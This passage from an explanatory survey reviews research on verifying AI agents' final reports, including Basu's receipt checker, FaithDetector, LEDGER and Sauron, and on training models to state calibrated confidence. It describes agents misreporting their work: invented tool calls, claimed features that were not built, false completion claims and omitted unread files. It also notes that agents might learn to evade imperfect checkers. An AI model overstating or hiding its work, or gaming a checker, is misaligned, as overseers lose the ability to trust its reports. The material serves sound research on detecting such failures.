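Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, built a checker that depends on how the agent knows each claim. The model labels its own claims, using categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, and software applies a different check to each kind. The main ones are:

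| Source of the claim | Example | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | "Alice sent you 3 emails" | The email search returned 3 results |
| Inference | "Alice seems worried about the deadline" | The emails behind the inference exist |
| Outside source | "according to Reuters" | The agent fetched a Reuters page |
| Absence | "no emails were found" | The search returned nothing |

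The software flags any claim without evidence as ungrounded. To stop a model from inventing a tool call, the program that runs the tools also signs a receipt for every call with a key the model never sees.

Basu tested this on 1,800 simulated responses, two-thirds of which contained an inserted error. The checker caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims of finding nothing. It added less than 15 milliseconds per response. Errors in real reports may be harder to catch than inserted ones.

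The check on inferences is also weak, because it confirms that the evidence exists but not that the conclusion follows. The assurance about the plugin would probably pass, since the agent had run a test. The method also depends on the model supplying the labels. Claude models did so about 92% of the time and open-weight models about 85%, and the software treats a response without labels as entirely ungrounded.

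### FaithDetector

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built with GPT-6 Astra, also checks whether the evidence is strong enough for the claim. It receives the complete report and the record of the work up to that point, but not the user's later complaints. Its instructions are based on the kinds of error the researchers found in other reports. For each claim, it returns a verdict, the relevant evidence and a reason.

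For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They tested both versions on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, which one researcher had labeled and another had verified. The published rates work out to these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 421 of 484 (86.98%) | 289 of 484 (59.71%) |
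| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 of 1,872 (2.2%) | 78 of 1,872 (4.2%) |
| Flags that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 for unfaithful claims with the F1 for faithful ones. Most of the improvement came from unfaithful claims, where F1 rose from 67.92% to 88.91%. A flag from FaithDetector multiplied the odds that a claim was unfaithful by about 39, compared with about 14 for the simple question.

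In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls. The code instead required the user to click a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, but asking the simple question did not reveal it.

FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged one agent's claim that installing packages had created a file called package-lock.json, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterward. But the file had not existed before, the installation succeeded, and installation normally creates that file.

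The researchers caution that their labels may share some of the detector's errors. The two versions also differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which part of FaithDetector's design helped.

### Helping people find the evidence

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that makes the evidence for a coding agent's claims easier to find and leaves a human reviewer to judge them. The system runs alongside the agent and turns its transcript into a graph. The points in the graph are commands, messages, files and plots, connected by labeled links such as "uses", "produces", "checked_by" and "supports". A reviewer can start at a claim in the final report and follow the links back to the original output.

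In one session, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. The function finds a short route that visits given points in order. After the first version passed its tests, the agent looked at how the library handles missing points and added a safeguard and a test for it. The final report mentioned one passing run, but the graph separated the tests of the main function from the test of the safeguard, so a reviewer could see what each covered.

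The system copies the underlying records exactly, but a language model decides how to group them and which links to draw. The model can therefore link a claim to evidence that doesn't support it. Kim and colleagues present two example sessions but don't measure whether reviewers find more errors or work faster with the graph.

### Starting from the task instead of the report

A claim checker can miss problems that the agent leaves out, such as the unread files that Grok-4.6 usually didn't mention in OverclaimBench.

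*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) avoids this problem by starting from a list of requirements for the task. In its example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a savings report, and the agent replies only that it has done so. The paper's system, Sauron, checks 30 requirements and finds that the saved report gives an Amazon total of $1,147, while the account data the agent retrieved gives $1,832.48.

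One model searches the final state and the transcript, then proposes findings and cites the source of each. Software checks exact values. A separate model call checks findings that need interpretation, and it receives only the finding and the cited passage so that the first model's reasoning can't influence it.

The researchers compared Sauron with four other checkers on 100 simulated personal-assistant runs. People had judged 2,586 requirements in these runs and marked about 30% as unmet. All five checkers used GPT-5.6 Sol:

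| Checker | What it could inspect | F1 for unmet requirements | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and transcript | 0.96 | $2.98 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | $3.88 |
| Archipelago | Changes to the state | 0.92 | $20.58 |
| Autorubric | Agent's response | 0.65 | $0.76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and transcript | 0.52 | $2.35 |

The judge that read only the agent's response was cheapest but much less accurate than the three best checkers. Access to the records did not guarantee accuracy, since Agent-as-a-Judge could inspect as much as Sauron and scored lowest. Its designers built it for programming tasks, which may partly explain its low score.

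Sauron's accuracy also depends on a good list of requirements. Tasks in this test had 26 requirements on average, and a checker of this kind won't look for a problem that no requirement covers.

### Missing records

Some claims can't be checked against the record. Yang and colleagues began with 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded or corrected. For 56 of them (14%), the records did not show the relevant state of the work, so the researchers could not classify the error.

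Checkers differ in how they handle missing evidence. Sauron marks a requirement as unmet if it runs out of budget before reaching a verdict. This protects users from false success, but it counts unfinished checks as failures, which can make an agent look worse than it is. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) recommends withholding a verdict when the evidence is insufficient. Its method requires a list of the records that should exist, so that missing ones are noticeable. On 1,392 historical records, the method reproduced the results of a manual audit.

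Even with a complete transcript, readers can't verify some claims, such as that a program will handle next month's traffic or that a market survey is comprehensive. For these claims they still depend partly on the agent's confidence, so it matters whether the wording conveys that confidence accurately.

### Prompting for more faithful hedges

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether better instructions could make a model's hedges match its internal confidence. They scored each answer with this formula:

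faithfulness = 1 − average gap between how certain each statement sounds and the model's confidence in it

Another language model rated how certain each statement sounded, and the researchers estimated the tested model's confidence from 20 repeated answers. If a statement sounds 90% certain but the model's confidence is 60%, the statement scores 0.7. To compare models, the researchers averaged the scores within ten bands of confidence and then across the bands. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5.

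Most models scored around 0.5 or lower when they weren't asked to express uncertainty, and a simple request to do so helped somewhat. MetaFaith has one language model write detailed instructions for another. The most effective instructions described the model as highly aware of its own confidence and gave examples of hedges. Across ten datasets, they raised the average score by up to 0.24 over the simple request. Human raters preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time.

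Much of the gain comes from the example hedges. When the researchers removed the description of self-awareness but kept the examples, four models still showed roughly half to three-quarters of the improvement on a set of factual questions.

In Liu and Cohan's experiments, similar instructions made different hedges harder to tell apart. Both results can be true if the instructions mainly make a model hedge where it would otherwise sound certain, but don't make its choice between "probably" and "possibly" more meaningful.

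### Training hedges to match confidence

Training can teach a model to choose hedges that match how consistently it answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers to each question and measured how often the answers agreed. They then added a matching hedge to each answer, such as "likely" for agreement between 55% and 70%, and trained the model on the hedged answers.

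In one 13-billion-parameter model, faithfulness rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on questions like those in training. It reached 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, later tested this method on a wider range of tasks, including math and science. They compared it with MetaFaith and with their own method, metacognitive feedback. Metacognitive feedback trains a model to attach a percentage to each sentence and rewards percentages that match the model's internal confidence. An answer whose percentages match well counts for more if the model also correctly predicted how good the match would be. A second model can then turn the percentages into hedges.

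The researchers trained on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and tested on ten datasets that included it. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, using a revised version of the faithfulness score:

| Method | Faithfulness on PopQA | Average on ten datasets | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added method | 0.53 | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith instructions | 0.53 | 0.63 | 51% |
| Training on hedged answers | 0.57 | 0.67 | 38% |
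| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.75 | 0.51 | 59% |
| Metacognitive feedback | 0.85 | 0.83 | 57% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the score on PopQA but not the average score, so gains on familiar questions don't always carry over to other tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, the same training also worked well on new tasks. Training on hedged answers lowered Qwen's accuracy by 17 points, far more than in the original study, but didn't lower Llama's.

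Confident answers can be wrong even when the faithfulness score is high, because repeated answers can agree on a false fact. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit for a method that rewrites hedges after the model has answered. The new hedges can be no more accurate than the confidence estimate they are based on, and the best estimate tested in that paper also required repeated answers.

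### Rewarding confidence that matches results

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained models on whether their answers were correct. In one version, the model ends its response with a confidence p between 0 and 1 and receives this reward:

reward for a right answer = 2p − p²

reward for a wrong answer = −p²

If the model's true chance of being right is q and it states a probability of p, its average reward is 2qp − p², which is highest when p equals q. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average by saying 60%, but only 0.27 by overstating its chance as 90% or understating it as 30%.

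Training reduced the calibration error from 0.38 to 0.05, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Because most answers were wrong, lowering every confidence score could have produced much of the drop in calibration error. But the trained model's confidence must also have been higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones. The average squared gap between confidence and correctness fell from 0.50 to 0.17, and using the model's overall success rate as the confidence for every answer would have given 0.23.

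In the other version, the model learns to write a special "uncertain" marker while it is still reasoning. The rewards are:

| Answer | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2.0 | 0 |

If the chance of being right is q, the average reward is 7q − 2 without the marker and 3.5q with it. The marker therefore raises the average reward only when q is below about 57%. Guo and colleagues also penalized responses with more than two markers.

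Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but the share of responses with the required answer line also rose, from 59% to nearly 100%, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from following the format.

The researchers also tested the marker together with a small classifier based on the model's internal activity. The combination flagged 576 of 653 wrong answers (88%), and 83% of the flagged answers were wrong. When an answer is flagged, a program can look up more information before the model gives its final answer.

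Guo and colleagues tested only factual questions and note that coding and longer agent tasks may need several kinds of marker. The rewards would also require a reliable check of the outcome, which an LLM judge can't always provide.

### Costs and side effects

Checking adds work to every run, while most of the work of training is done once. Eikema and colleagues needed about 15 hours to prepare their training data and 2.5 hours to train each model on a single high-end chip. Their model then adds hedges without repeated sampling. MetaFaith needs no training, only longer instructions. These methods can also cover claims that can't be checked against a record, but the evidence for them comes from questions with short or checkable answers rather than agents' final reports.

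Developers could combine the approaches by using an agent's stated confidence to choose which runs to check closely. That would save money but miss failures in which the agent was confidently wrong, so they would also need to check some confident runs.

Developers could also use a checker's verdicts to train agents, but Yang and colleagues warn that an agent might learn to evade an imperfect checker. An agent that loses points only for false claims could also learn to say as little as possible. Yang and colleagues propose testing a scoring system with three reports of the same work: one overstated, one faithful and one that hedges too much. The work should get the same score each time, and the faithful report should score highest. For the agent that overstated its tooltip work, a faithful report would list the places it had updated and the one that still needed the tooltip.
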